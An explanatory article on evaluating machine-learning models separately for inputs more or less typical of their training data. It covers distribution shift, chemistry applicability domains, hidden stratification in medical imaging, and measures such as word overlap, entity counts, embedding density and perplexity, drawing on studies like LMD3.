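# Stratifying AI evaluation results by how typical each input is of the training distribution

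## What a pooled score averages over and what makes an input typical

Stratified evaluation sorts test inputs into groups and reports a machine-learning model's performance on each group, rather than giving one score for the whole test. The groups can be based on any property of the inputs, such as the language of a question, the age of a patient, or the length of a document. One version groups inputs by how typical they are of the model's training data. Models tend to do better on inputs that resemble many of their training examples than on inputs that resemble few, and a single benchmark score combines results on both in whatever proportion the benchmark's makers chose.

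The usual score is a pooled average, which counts every test input equally. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of inputs whose results the evaluator reports separately. If each input belongs to exactly one stratum, the pooled average equals the average of the stratum scores, weighted by the number of inputs in each stratum.

### The pooling formula

Suppose a test has n inputs, of which nₖ fall in stratum k, and the model answers a fraction aₖ of that stratum correctly. The number of correct answers is the sum of nₖaₖ over all strata. Dividing by n gives the pooled average A:

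A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …, where wₖ = nₖ/n

The pooled average is the mean of the stratum accuracies, weighted by each stratum's share of the test set. These weights don't account for how much a stratum matters or how often its inputs appear in actual use.

Take a test in which 90% of the inputs are of common kinds and 10% are of rare kinds, and two models with quite different profiles:

| | Common inputs | Rare inputs | Pooled, 90% common | Pooled, 50% common |
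|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Model 2 | 92% | 77% | 90.5% | 84.5% |

Model 2 is three points worse than Model 1 on common inputs and 27 points better on rare ones. Common inputs count nine times as much in the pooled score, so the two models tie. The last column gives the scores they would get if half of the inputs were rare. With two strata, each model's score drops by the increase in the rare share times the gap between its accuracy on common and rare inputs. The drop is 0.4 × 45 = 18 points for Model 1 and 0.4 × 15 = 6 points for Model 2.

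*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) states the general version for any number of groups, in terms of risk (average loss). The effect of a new mix depends on how much the group proportions change, how much risk differs between groups, and whether the high-risk groups gain or lose share. If all groups have the same risk, changing the mix does not affect the pooled risk, so stratifying reveals little and the pooled average is a fair summary.

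The formula holds for any score that is a mean over inputs, such as accuracy or average loss. It generally doesn't hold for scores that compare inputs with one another.

### Shift, typicality and density

In the example, "rare" meant rare in the test set. Such inputs are also poorly covered in training when the test set is a random sample of the data that supplied the training examples. But a benchmark's makers may well have collected unusual inputs on purpose, in which case inputs that are common in the test set can be poorly covered in training.

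Distribution shift is a difference between the dataset a model learned from and the dataset it is tested or used on. Typicality is how well a reference distribution, usually the training data, covers a single input. One way to measure typicality is training density, which is how much training data lies near the input under a stated measure of distance. Other measures, such as how often the person named in a question appears in the training documents, may give different results.

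Suppose a company trains a classifier to label social-media posts as positive or negative, using posts from one platform, and then runs it on a second platform. A fresh random sample from the first platform involves no distribution shift, but it will contain a few posts unlike almost anything in the training set. If the second platform carries the same topics in different proportions, there is a shift, even though every post may resemble thousands of training posts. The density of training posts around a given post also depends on how distance is measured. A sarcastic complaint shares most of its vocabulary with sincere praise, so a distance based on words places it in a dense region, while a distance sensitive to tone might not.

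The same two platforms can illustrate the main kinds of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label doesn't. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives this example: a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms, but the distribution of posts may differ. Under *concept shift*, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct labels change, as when users of the first platform write "sick" as a complaint and users of the second write it as praise. Under *subpopulation shift*, as *ProME* (2026) defines it, the distribution within each group of inputs stays the same and only the group proportions change, as when both platforms have film reviews and customer complaints but the second has far more complaints. The pooling formula describes this last kind of shift, since the aₖ stay fixed and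 the wₖ change.

Subpopulation shift also has the broadest evidence for a typicality gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that models often perform poorly on subgroups underrepresented in training. It compares 20 existing algorithms on 12 datasets from vision, language and healthcare, using over 10,000 trained models. The algorithms improved robustness under some types of subgroup shift but not others, so an evaluator who finds a stratum with low scores still has to work out which type of shift caused them.

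A typicality score computed from the inputs alone can't detect concept shift. The post with "sick" in it is similar to many training posts, so it counts as typical, but it still gets the wrong label. Concept shift is defined by comparing the correct labels for the same input in two datasets, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this comparison is undefined when an input occurs in only one of them. The proposed solution is to pair inputs across the datasets by optimal transport (the way of moving one distribution onto the other that requires the least overall movement) and compare labels within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the same pairing and argues that it makes the shift possible to estimate from data.

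This matters most for the least typical inputs. If a model mislabels a post unlike anything in its training set, the rule may be different for such posts, or the model may never have learned how the rule applies to them. The training set has no labels for similar posts that could settle the question. The same ambiguity arises between groups within a single test set. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift across subgroups, where one mechanism generates the outcomes for everyone, from "outcome shift", where the mechanism varies by subgroup. Either could explain a gap between two strata.

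### Typical of what?

A typicality score means little until the evaluator names the reference distribution. For a current language model, the candidates include the huge body of text used for pretraining, the much smaller sets used for fine-tuning, and the data the model receives in use. Suppose the company built its sentiment classifier by fine-tuning a language model on complaints to banks. A film review is then typical of the pretraining text but atypical of the fine-tuning data, and it may be the most common kind of post on the second platform.

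The choice matters because thin coverage at different training stages causes different failures. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on knowledge that seldom appears in training text. It reports that a rare fact gives a sparse and noisy learning signal in pretraining, and that later updates from more frequent material often overwrite it. Fine-tuning on human feedback relies on a small dataset that leans heavily toward common cases, and the model learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. An evaluator who scored typicality against the pretraining text alone could therefore find the model declining to answer a question rated as well covered, and be unable to explain why.

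Models in use also face events and facts that emerged after their training data ended. Badhe and colleagues call these the "New Tail", where models often produce outdated information. A question about who holds some public office may have the same wording as thousands of training questions, and so be highly typical by that measure, even though its answer appears in none of them.

So the evaluator has to state both the reference data and the respect in which an input is typical of it. Badhe and colleagues find no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge in the literature. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sort the other factors by language, culture, specialist domain and time. In one of their cases, models do worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters than on the same languages in native script, even when the models appear to identify the user's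 intent. The content of such a message may be ordinary even though its written form is unusual.

The choice of reference depends on the purpose. Explaining why a model fails requires the training data from the relevant stage. To forecast how often users will encounter the failure, an evaluator needs the share of actual use that falls in each stratum. Those shares can replace the test-set weights in the pooling formula.

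### The applicability domain in chemistry

Long before the current generation of AI, chemists were asking whether a model suits a given input. Quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its molecular structure, and regulators sometimes accept the prediction in place of a laboratory test. In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five items of information that should accompany any such model. The third item in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". The accompanying note explains that QSAR models are reductionist, so they can predict reliably only for certain types of structure, physicochemical property and mechanism of action.

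Ojha and Roy (2018) applied the requirement in *Chemometric modeling of odor threshold property of diverse aroma components of wine*. They built a model from 64 aroma compounds, held back another 21 for testing, and measured each compound's distance to the model to check whether all 85 fell within the domain. The definition they quote requires prediction "by interpolation not extrapolation".

Over two decades, regulatory practice has shifted from checking the model to checking each prediction. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors check each substance against the model's applicability domain, because even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions in some conditions. They normally do not consider a prediction further if the substance is clearly outside the domain. If the substance is near the boundary, the prediction may still be usable, depending on a separate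 assessment of its reliability. The framework does not prescribe how to draw the boundary, which is probably wise because, as Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto note in *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* (2018), different distance methods give different results for molecules at the edge.

According to the framework, measured performance is also generally better on a narrower domain. A developer can therefore raise an accuracy figure without improving the model, by restricting the inputs to which the figure applies. The chemists address this by publishing the domain with the figure. Stratified evaluation keeps the atypical inputs in the test and reports how far accuracy falls on them, which is more informative than a rule that only accepts or rejects each input.

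### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

In medical imaging, the idea grew out of models failing on some of the cases that share a diagnostic label. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, and performance on each type can't be measured separately if the test data record only the label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for such unrecognised subsets, which may affect training, measured performance and patient outcomes. They tried three ways of finding the subsets: labelling finer subclasses in advance, having an expert look for patterns in the model's errors, and clustering the test images automatically.

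The second method produced their best-known result. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) showed no chest drain, the usual treatment. The team then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present and measured the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall score came mostly from patients already under treatment, although the untreated cases are the life-threatening ones.

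This may not be purely a typicality effect. Cases without a drain were less common, but they also lacked a conspicuous visual cue that the model could use, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. A different experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of coverage. The team trained a classifier on ordinary photographs sorted into broad classes, then removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data and retrained it, keeping the task and test pictures the same. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole class of marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

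The paper also contains a counterexample, in which the rarer subgroup scored higher. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, against 0.91 for abnormal cases overall. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. Metal is bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, whereas signs of worn joints are subtle and the radiologists' original labels for them were unreliable. Thin coverage lowers accuracy when other things are equal, but real subgroups often differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

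Later papers have repeatedly addressed how to find the strata. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the metadata developers have, so slicing by recorded age, sex or hospital can miss them. A typicality score is appealing largely because it needs no such records. However, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), methods that flag images by distance catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle variations in how a scanner acquired the image, some of which lower performance.

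To stratify an evaluation by typicality, the evaluator first names the reference distribution and defines what counts as typical of it. They then give every test input a typicality score and form groups using the scores or a known difference between datasets. Next, they rule out confounds, which are properties such as difficulty or length that vary with typicality and could produce the same performance gap. It makes sense to fix the strata only after these steps, and then to estimate performance in each with its uncertainty, check on new data whether the strata still predict where the model does badly, and report the result.

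## Scoring typicality when the training data can be searched

If a model's training data are public, an evaluator can score how typical a test input is by searching the data for similar text. Existing scores measure similarity by shared words, shared names, exact matching sequences, or closeness between embeddings (vectors that represent texts, with similar content placed close together).

Few recent models have searchable training data. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024), which contains the main early test of this approach, describes full access to a new model's training set as increasingly rare. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and from models that researchers trained themselves. Evaluators of closed models have to rely on stand-ins such as perplexity.

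### Word overlap

The simplest score compares sets of words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A test input's maximum Jaccard similarity is its highest similarity to any single training text. Without capitals and common function words, the test question "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes the set {kill, python, process}. A training question about killing a python, the snake, becomes {kill, python}. The sets share two of their three distinct words, so the score is 0.67. A training question about the command for ending a script asks for nearly the same thing as the test question but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

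Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, used this score to check how new their test prompts were. They had built a small classifier that flags unsafe prompts before a language model answers them, and they trained it on one dataset and tested it on others. For each test prompt they found the maximum similarity to any training prompt and placed it in one of ten intervals of width 0.1. They called scores below 0.3 low, scores from 0.3 up to 0.7 moderate, and anything higher high. Adding up their intervals for three of the six pairings gives:

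| Training set | Test set | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 99.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 92.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.9% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that most test prompts overlap little with the training data, and this is true of every pairing. But in the last row, which the paper counts as out-of-domain, 10.2% of the test prompts scored 0.9 or above, making them near-copies of something in the training set. The intervals would have made natural strata, with a classifier score for each, but the overlap tables give only the share of prompts in each interval.

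The maximum depends only on the best match, so an input with a single near-copy in the training data scores the same as an input with a thousand. Adding training data can raise the maximum but never lower it, so scores from training sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Word overlap also works poorly when the texts differ in length. If all ten distinct words of a question occur in an article with 400 distinct words, the similarity is 10/400, or 0.025, even if the article answers the question in full. Prompts are short, so word overlap suits a prompt classifier reasonably well, but it suits a corpus of long web pages much less.

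### Counting names

Counting how often the relevant material occurs avoids depending on a single match. For factual questions, that material is often a pair of names. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran entity linking software over pretraining datasets to match each mention of a person, place or thing to one identity, so that "Roosevelt" resolves to either Theodore or Franklin. For each question, they then counted the documents that contained the entities from both the question and its answer.

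Accuracy rose with the count across several question-answering datasets, several pretraining corpora and models of up to 176 billion parameters, and Kandpal and colleagues report evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data. Accuracy depended less on the count when the model was given retrieved documents. Stratifying by entity count should therefore show a smaller gap for a system that can search than for the same model on its own.

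The count is a proxy for how often the fact appears in the training data. A document that mentions both Dante and Florence adds to the count for "Where was Dante born?" even if it is about his exile. Questions about grammar or long division name no entities, so there is nothing to count. Badhe and colleagues describe knowledge in web text as following a steep power law, with most of it appearing rarely. It therefore makes sense to compare counts on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 3 documents to 30 is as large as the step from 3,000 to 30,000.

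### Counting exact sequences

For a language model, the most literal measure of coverage is how often the exact input occurred in training and what came next. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared these counts with the predictions of Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The empirical probability that a token follows a given context is:

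p(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context)

A model that could represent any distribution and minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce these frequencies exactly. Izzo measured how far each Pythia model's probabilities were from these frequencies using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

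Izzo sampled about 84,000 training contexts, drawing equal numbers from bins defined by length and number of occurrences. A uniform random sample would have shown little, because at most about 1% of its contexts would have been short enough to be likely to occur more than once. On 20% of the binned sample, the model matched the counts almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056.

The contexts that the models matched best were mostly frequent ones with a fixed continuation, such as a fragment of document markup that occurs 6.4 million times in the Pile. The models did worse on some frequent contexts with many possible continuations. For example, a line of Java code that declares a text variable, cut off where almost any variable name could come next, occurs 14,151 times, but the distance between the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions and the counts was still 0.79. Among contexts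 with at least 10,000 occurrences, the distance grew with the variety of continuations (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model) and shrank as the context got longer. A high count therefore shows that the model had plenty of evidence about an input, but not that it learned what the evidence implied.

The distance means something different for rare contexts. In the worst-matched tenth of the sample, the median context occurred twice. Izzo attributes these mismatches largely to noise in the counts, since one or two observed continuations are too few to show what could reasonably follow "there are some pretty serious challenges, like". The model's departure from the counts here is hardly a failure, because it results from not memorising chance continuations.

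Two of Izzo's side results help an evaluator who wants to use sequence counts. The first is that an evaluator can count occurrences anywhere in the corpus. Pythia trained on windows of 2,048 tokens and predicted each token from everything before it in the window, so Izzo counted contexts both across the whole corpus and only at the start of a window. The models agreed better with the whole-corpus counts, and moving the starting point by 1 token or by 1,024 made almost no difference. The second result is that some of what a small model does on a single input is due to chance, so no typicality score will predict it. Izzo compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Two runs of the 70-million-parameter model differed from each other more, on average, than the model differed from the counts. Larger models were more stable.

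The method's main limit is that it covers only sequences that occur in the training data. Most test questions of any substantial length have a count of zero. Izzo chose not to back off to shorter pieces of the question because the backed-off distribution has no principled connection to the training loss.

### Counting words

Single words have the opposite problem, since nearly all of them occur somewhere in the training data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four public corpora and found that each corpus contained almost all of the benchmarks' vocabulary. The presence or absence of words therefore could not explain why models trained on one corpus scored higher than models trained on another, but the corpora did differ in how often those words occurred.

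Kim and colleagues measure this with unigram cross-entropy. Let Q(w) be the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) its share of the corpus. Then:

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

A word that makes up one in a thousand words of the corpus adds about 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a one-in-a-million word adds about 20. A low total means the benchmark mostly uses words that are common in the corpus.

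They trained models of three sizes, up to 3.36 billion parameters, and tested them on ten benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. On every benchmark, corpora with lower cross-entropy produced higher accuracy. Since corpora also differ in quality and genre, they then varied the word mix within a single corpus. They ranked the documents of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, by how much each one raised the cross-entropy with seven target benchmarks, and trained models on the best 20, 40, 60 or 80%, always with the same total amount of text. Accuracy on the seven targets rose each time the share was reduced, by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. On a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the gain on the targets was smaller, about 8 points per bit.

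Benchmark questions that had leaked into the corpus could raise both the word match and the accuracy. The team removed DCLM documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark item, then repeated the selection and training. The gain fell from 4.13 points to 3.40, so most of it did not depend on leaks of this kind, although the filter would miss paraphrased questions.

The study compares training corpora on a fixed benchmark, so even a strong result doesn't show which items a given model will get wrong. Kim and colleagues also used the formula to score single prompts, in order to choose which of several small models should draft text for a larger one to verify. This made generation faster, but it wasn't a test of accuracy. For evidence on single items, they cite *Lexical popularity* (2026), by Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, as finding that the popularity of a test item's words correlates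 with performance.

Cross-entropy did not rank the corpora correctly on benchmarks of grammar, arithmetic or non-English text. Word frequencies don't capture word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Embeddings capture some of the meaning that word counts miss. The evaluator uses an embedding model to turn every training text and test input into a vector, then finds the training vectors closest to each input's vector. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ideally, the question about the Python process now lies close to the one about ending a script and far from the one about snakes.

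Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, computed both an input's similarity to the closest training document and its average similarity to the closest 1,000. The two scores were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95. The average is still safer in principle, because one odd document can't determine it.

The search is slow. C4, one of the two corpora that Yauney and colleagues used, comes to 365 million vectors of 768 numbers each. With a distributed database, comparing one input with the entire corpus took 74 seconds for C4 and 90 seconds for the Pile. At 90 seconds per question, a benchmark of 14,000 questions would take about two weeks.

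Searching a sample takes less compute, but it finds few of the nearest neighbours. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search for benchmark material in the training data of Olmo 3, a more recent model whose training data is public. The search covers 1% of the pretraining text and all of three smaller datasets from later stages of training. If a test question has one near-copy in the pretraining text, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing it. The chance of containing at least one is about 10% with ten near-copies and 63% with a hundred. The sample would therefore reveal which questions have very many near-copies, but most of the others would wrongly appear to have none.

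### Kernel density

Nearest-neighbour scores need a rule for how many neighbours to use. Kernel density estimation uses every training point and gives the close ones more weight. For a test input q and training points x₁ to xₙ, the density is:

density(q) = (1/n) × [K(x₁, q) + K(x₂, q) + … + K(xₙ, q)]

The kernel K turns a distance into a weight. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two vectors and h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

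Suppose the training set has only three points, at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from question A. With h = 0.5 the weights are 0.923, 0.607 and 0.135, and their average is 0.555. With h = 0.1 the nearest point has a weight of 0.135 and the other two have practically none, so the average drops to 0.045. The size of the number has no meaning by itself, because it depends so heavily on h. What an evaluator uses is the order in which it ranks the inputs, and that can change too. Compare question B, for which all three points lie at distance 0.4:

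| | Question A | Question B | Which is more typical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest point | 0.2 | 0.4 | A |
| Average distance | 0.57 | 0.40 | B |
| Density, h = 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.726 | B |
| Density, h = 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0003 | A |

A narrow bandwidth favours inputs with at least one very close match, so it works better when the model answers from a memorised near-copy. A wide bandwidth favours inputs with many moderately close matches, so it works better when the model combines what it learned from many related texts.

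### LMD3 with leaked paraphrases

In "LMD3: Language Model Data Density Dependence", Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked whether training data density predicts how well a language model does on individual inputs. They first ran a controlled experiment, raising the density around particular test questions and measuring the effect on performance on those questions.

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The team picked 1,000 of its 14,042 test questions at random and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times, including the answer options. They then fine-tuned several versions of Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on about 100,000 practice questions mixed with different amounts of leaked test material. The leaked material ranged from none to three paraphrases plus an exact copy of each chosen question.

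They first checked whether the embedding placed the paraphrases near the originals. A search for the ten nearest neighbours recovered over 92% of the planted copies and paraphrases. Density at a bandwidth of 0.1 separated the leaked questions from the rest clearly when the training set included exact copies, and less clearly when it included only paraphrases.

In the team's regression, which controlled for subject and question length, an exact copy of a question in the training data multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Paraphrases also helped. Density, which the team had computed without looking at the model's outputs, predicted both accuracy and perplexity (p < .001 for each). The accuracy regression has a test statistic of over 16,000, which looks more like a numerical problem in the fit than evidence. But the perplexity regression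 has an ordinary test statistic, and the plots also show accuracy rising with density.

Because the questions stayed the same and only their support in the training data changed, the experiment rules out the explanation that dense questions are simply easier. But planted copies are an extreme case of density, and the team also ran a second experiment that removed training questions on one broad subject area at a time, 2,000 to 4,000 per area. Density around the affected test questions fell as expected, but performance changed little and inconsistently. Removing the mathematics questions had an outsize effect on biology. The team calls the results inconclusive, though they do suggest that density matters less when it comes from texts on the same subject than when it comes from copies of the same question. However, the deleted questions were a small part of the fine-tuning data, and Llama 2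 had presumably learned a good deal about each subject in pretraining.

### LMD3 at pretraining scale

The second half of the study used the natural variation in density across a real pretraining corpus. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided a deduplicated version of the Pile into about 3.5 billion overlapping 50-word segments. They measured the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B on three sets of text: 10,000 segments from the corpus itself, the MMLU test questions, and 10,000 prompts from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with reference responses.

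Summing over 3.5 billion points for every input was impractical, so they split the density in two. For each input they computed one density from its 1,000 nearest neighbours and another from 10,000 randomly chosen segments, which stood in for the rest of the corpus. With k near neighbours out of n segments, the estimate of the full density is:

density = (k/n) × near density + ((n − k)/n) × random density

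On segments from the corpus, the two parts gave opposite trends. Perplexity fell sharply as the near density rose, as expected, but it increased slightly and unsteadily as the random density rose. The team tentatively suggests that this is because a text with a small average distance to random other texts is "close to nothing in particular". A vague, generic sentence may have a little in common with everything in the corpus without closely resembling any of it.

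The formula also shows why the team had to look at the two parts separately. The fraction k/n is 1,000 divided by 3.5 billion, or about 0.0000003, and the 1,000 neighbours would add no more than that to the total even if they were all exact copies of the input. At a bandwidth of 0.5, an unrelated segment, with a vector at right angles to the input's, has a weight of about 0.018. Nearly the whole corpus consists of such segments, so together they contribute about 60,000 times as much as the neighbours could. A full density estimate over a large corpus, at a wide bandwidth, therefore measures almost entirely how generic the text is. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the weight of an unrelated segment is practically zero, so the neighbours do affect the estimate.

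The team's regressions for near density, and for the plain average distance to the nearest neighbours, gave these results:

| Text that Pythia 6.9B had to predict | Higher near density | Shorter average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of the Pile | Lower perplexity (p < .001) | Lower perplexity (p < .001) |
| MMLU questions | No effect (p = .95) | Lower perplexity (p < .001) |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Lower perplexity (p = .001) | Lower perplexity (p = .002) |
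| OpenOrca prompts | Lower perplexity (p < .001) | Lower perplexity (p = .001) |
| OpenOrca reference responses | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Average distance predicted the perplexity of MMLU questions, but near density did not. Both measures summarise the distances to an input's nearest neighbours, so the null result applies to one way of combining those distances and doesn't show that coverage is irrelevant to these questions. The regression table also labels the distance as an average over ten neighbours, whereas near density uses 1,000, so the density may include many texts that have little to do with the question.

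Kirchenbauer and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between questions and answers. The two perplexities may measure different things. The perplexity of a question depends on how predictable its wording is, including the wrong options, and exam questions share many stock phrases across subjects. The perplexity of the correct answer, given the question, depends more on whether the model knows the material, which the surrounding training data should help with. If this is right, evaluators should care more about the result for answers, since benchmark scores depend on them.

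The effects at pretraining scale were small, as the team acknowledges, and were measured in perplexity. This half of the study did not test whether Pythia chose the right option more often on questions in denser regions, which a stratified accuracy report would need to show.

### Does similarity predict accuracy?

Yauney and colleagues tested directly whether similarity to the training data predicts accuracy, and mostly found that it did not. Similarity did matter in their first experiment. They translated English classification tasks into other languages and gave them to Pythia 6.9B, which had learned mostly from English text. Translation made the text less like the training data without changing the task, and performance fell. When they translated only the first 25, 50 or 75% of each example, performance tended to fall gradually as the translated share grew.

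The relationship disappeared across different tasks. The team computed six measures of similarity between each multiple-choice task in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of language tasks, and each model's training corpus. The measures included word-pair frequencies, embedding similarity and perplexity. None correlated significantly with accuracy for any model. The measures also did not correlate significantly with one another, so an evaluator who switched measures could end up with quite different strata.

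Comparing tasks doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of difficulty, as the team showed by giving Pythia two tasks with the same forum posts. Pythia could tell whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science, but it did no better than chance at telling whether the post dated from before or after noon, even though the posts were equally similar to the Pile in both tasks. So the team also compared individual examples within each task. The examples the model got right were not consistently closer to their nearest training document than the ones it got wrong. A T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks, gave the same result, whether they measured similarity to the pretraining data or to the fine-tuning data.

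Kirchenbauer and colleagues present their findings as a partial answer to Yauney and colleagues' paper and argue that the right measure can explain significant variance. The results conflict less than that suggests. Both studies found that performance changes when the task is held fixed and its support in the training data changes, through translation in one study and planted copies in the other. For natural variation within a benchmark, LMD3 found small effects on perplexity, using over 14,000 questions. Yauney and colleagues looked for effects on accuracy in at most 100 examples from each BIG-bench Lite task. If a model gets half of such examples right, the difference in accuracy between the more similar half and the less similar half has a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of 5 or 10 points would be indistinguishable from noise. The comparison across tasks has even less power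 because it rests on fewer than 20 tasks, and one correlation of −0.67 in the expected direction was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The studies also compare texts of different lengths. Yauney and colleagues embedded whole documents, while LMD3 used 50-word segments. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Yauney and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that the tasks in both benchmarks may all be so similar to the training data that the remaining differences don't matter. They rule out fairly convincingly the strong version of the similarity hypothesis, in which similarity to the training data is the main factor in whether a model gets a benchmark item right, but they state that they have not disproved the hypothesis itself.

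Entity counts have worked better than general similarity scores. Kandpal and colleagues found a clear relationship between entity counts and accuracy on single questions, probably because the count tracks the specific fact the question needs. An embedding of the same question mixes that fact with the topic, phrasing and format. When a test depends on something identifiable like this, counting how often it appears in the training data is likely to produce strata that differ more in accuracy than those from a general density score.

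### Choices that change the score

The choice of embedding model seems to have little effect on overall results. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared a small off-the-shelf model with embeddings from Llama 2 itself and found no significant difference in their fine-tuning experiments. Yauney and colleagues got similar results from two embedding models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a larger comparison, in which researchers selected pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trained models on the selection. Average accuracy ranged from 60.1 to 62.5 across four embedding models, a difference the researchers called minimal. But overall results can stay the same even when many inputs move to a different stratum. An evaluator can check for this by scoring just a few hundred inputs with a second embedding model and counting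 how many change strata.

The same 2025 paper found that how the similarities are combined had a larger effect. Matching documents to individual benchmark examples gave an accuracy of 62.2, compared with 58.3 for matching them to an average of all the examples. This fits LMD3's finding that closeness to particular texts was informative, unlike closeness to the corpus in general.

Bandwidth has no established correct value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried several and settled on 0.1 for detecting leaks and 0.5 for the pretraining experiments. When they widened it in the leak experiment, the densities of leaked and unleaked questions moved closer together. The evaluator should either fix the bandwidth before looking at accuracy or try several values and report them all. Otherwise, it is easy to pick the one that gives the largest gap.

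Segment length may matter most, and there is the least evidence about it. If one sentence in a 2,000-word article on digestion answers a question about an enzyme, an embedding of the whole article represents digestion in general and may not be especially close to the question. An embedding of the 50 words around the sentence will probably be much closer. A single segment containing the whole corpus would give the same score to repeated and unique material, while segments of one token each would reduce the method to counting words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose 50 words because a short paragraph is about that long, and overlapped consecutive segments by 10 words to make the search less likely to miss a passage that straddled a boundary. This turned 134 million documents into 3.5 billion segments, about 26 per document. They say that the choice of length is probably critical to the outcome,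 and that they lacked the resources to test another.

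## Scoring typicality when the training data are closed

Developers release most leading language models without their training data, so an evaluator has to infer typicality from proxies. The usual ones are how well the model predicts the text, how often the relevant names occur in a public corpus, how many people read about them, when the text appeared, and how much text exists in its language.

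Even a model's developers may struggle to describe its training distribution. After pretraining, they train the model further on human ratings of its answers, on text that other models wrote, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which change as it improves, so there is no fixed set of documents to search. Text from other models passes on part of what those models learned from data that the developer may never have had. A question can therefore be rare in every file the developer has and still resemble something the model trained on many times.

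Researchers can test a proxy for typicality on the few models whose training data are public by comparing it with counts from the real corpus. Several did so in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results.

### The model's own perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of a text's N tokens into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N])

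If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, its perplexity on that text is 3.2. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from three equally likely options. Training raises the probability of the training text, so text that resembles it should have low perplexity.

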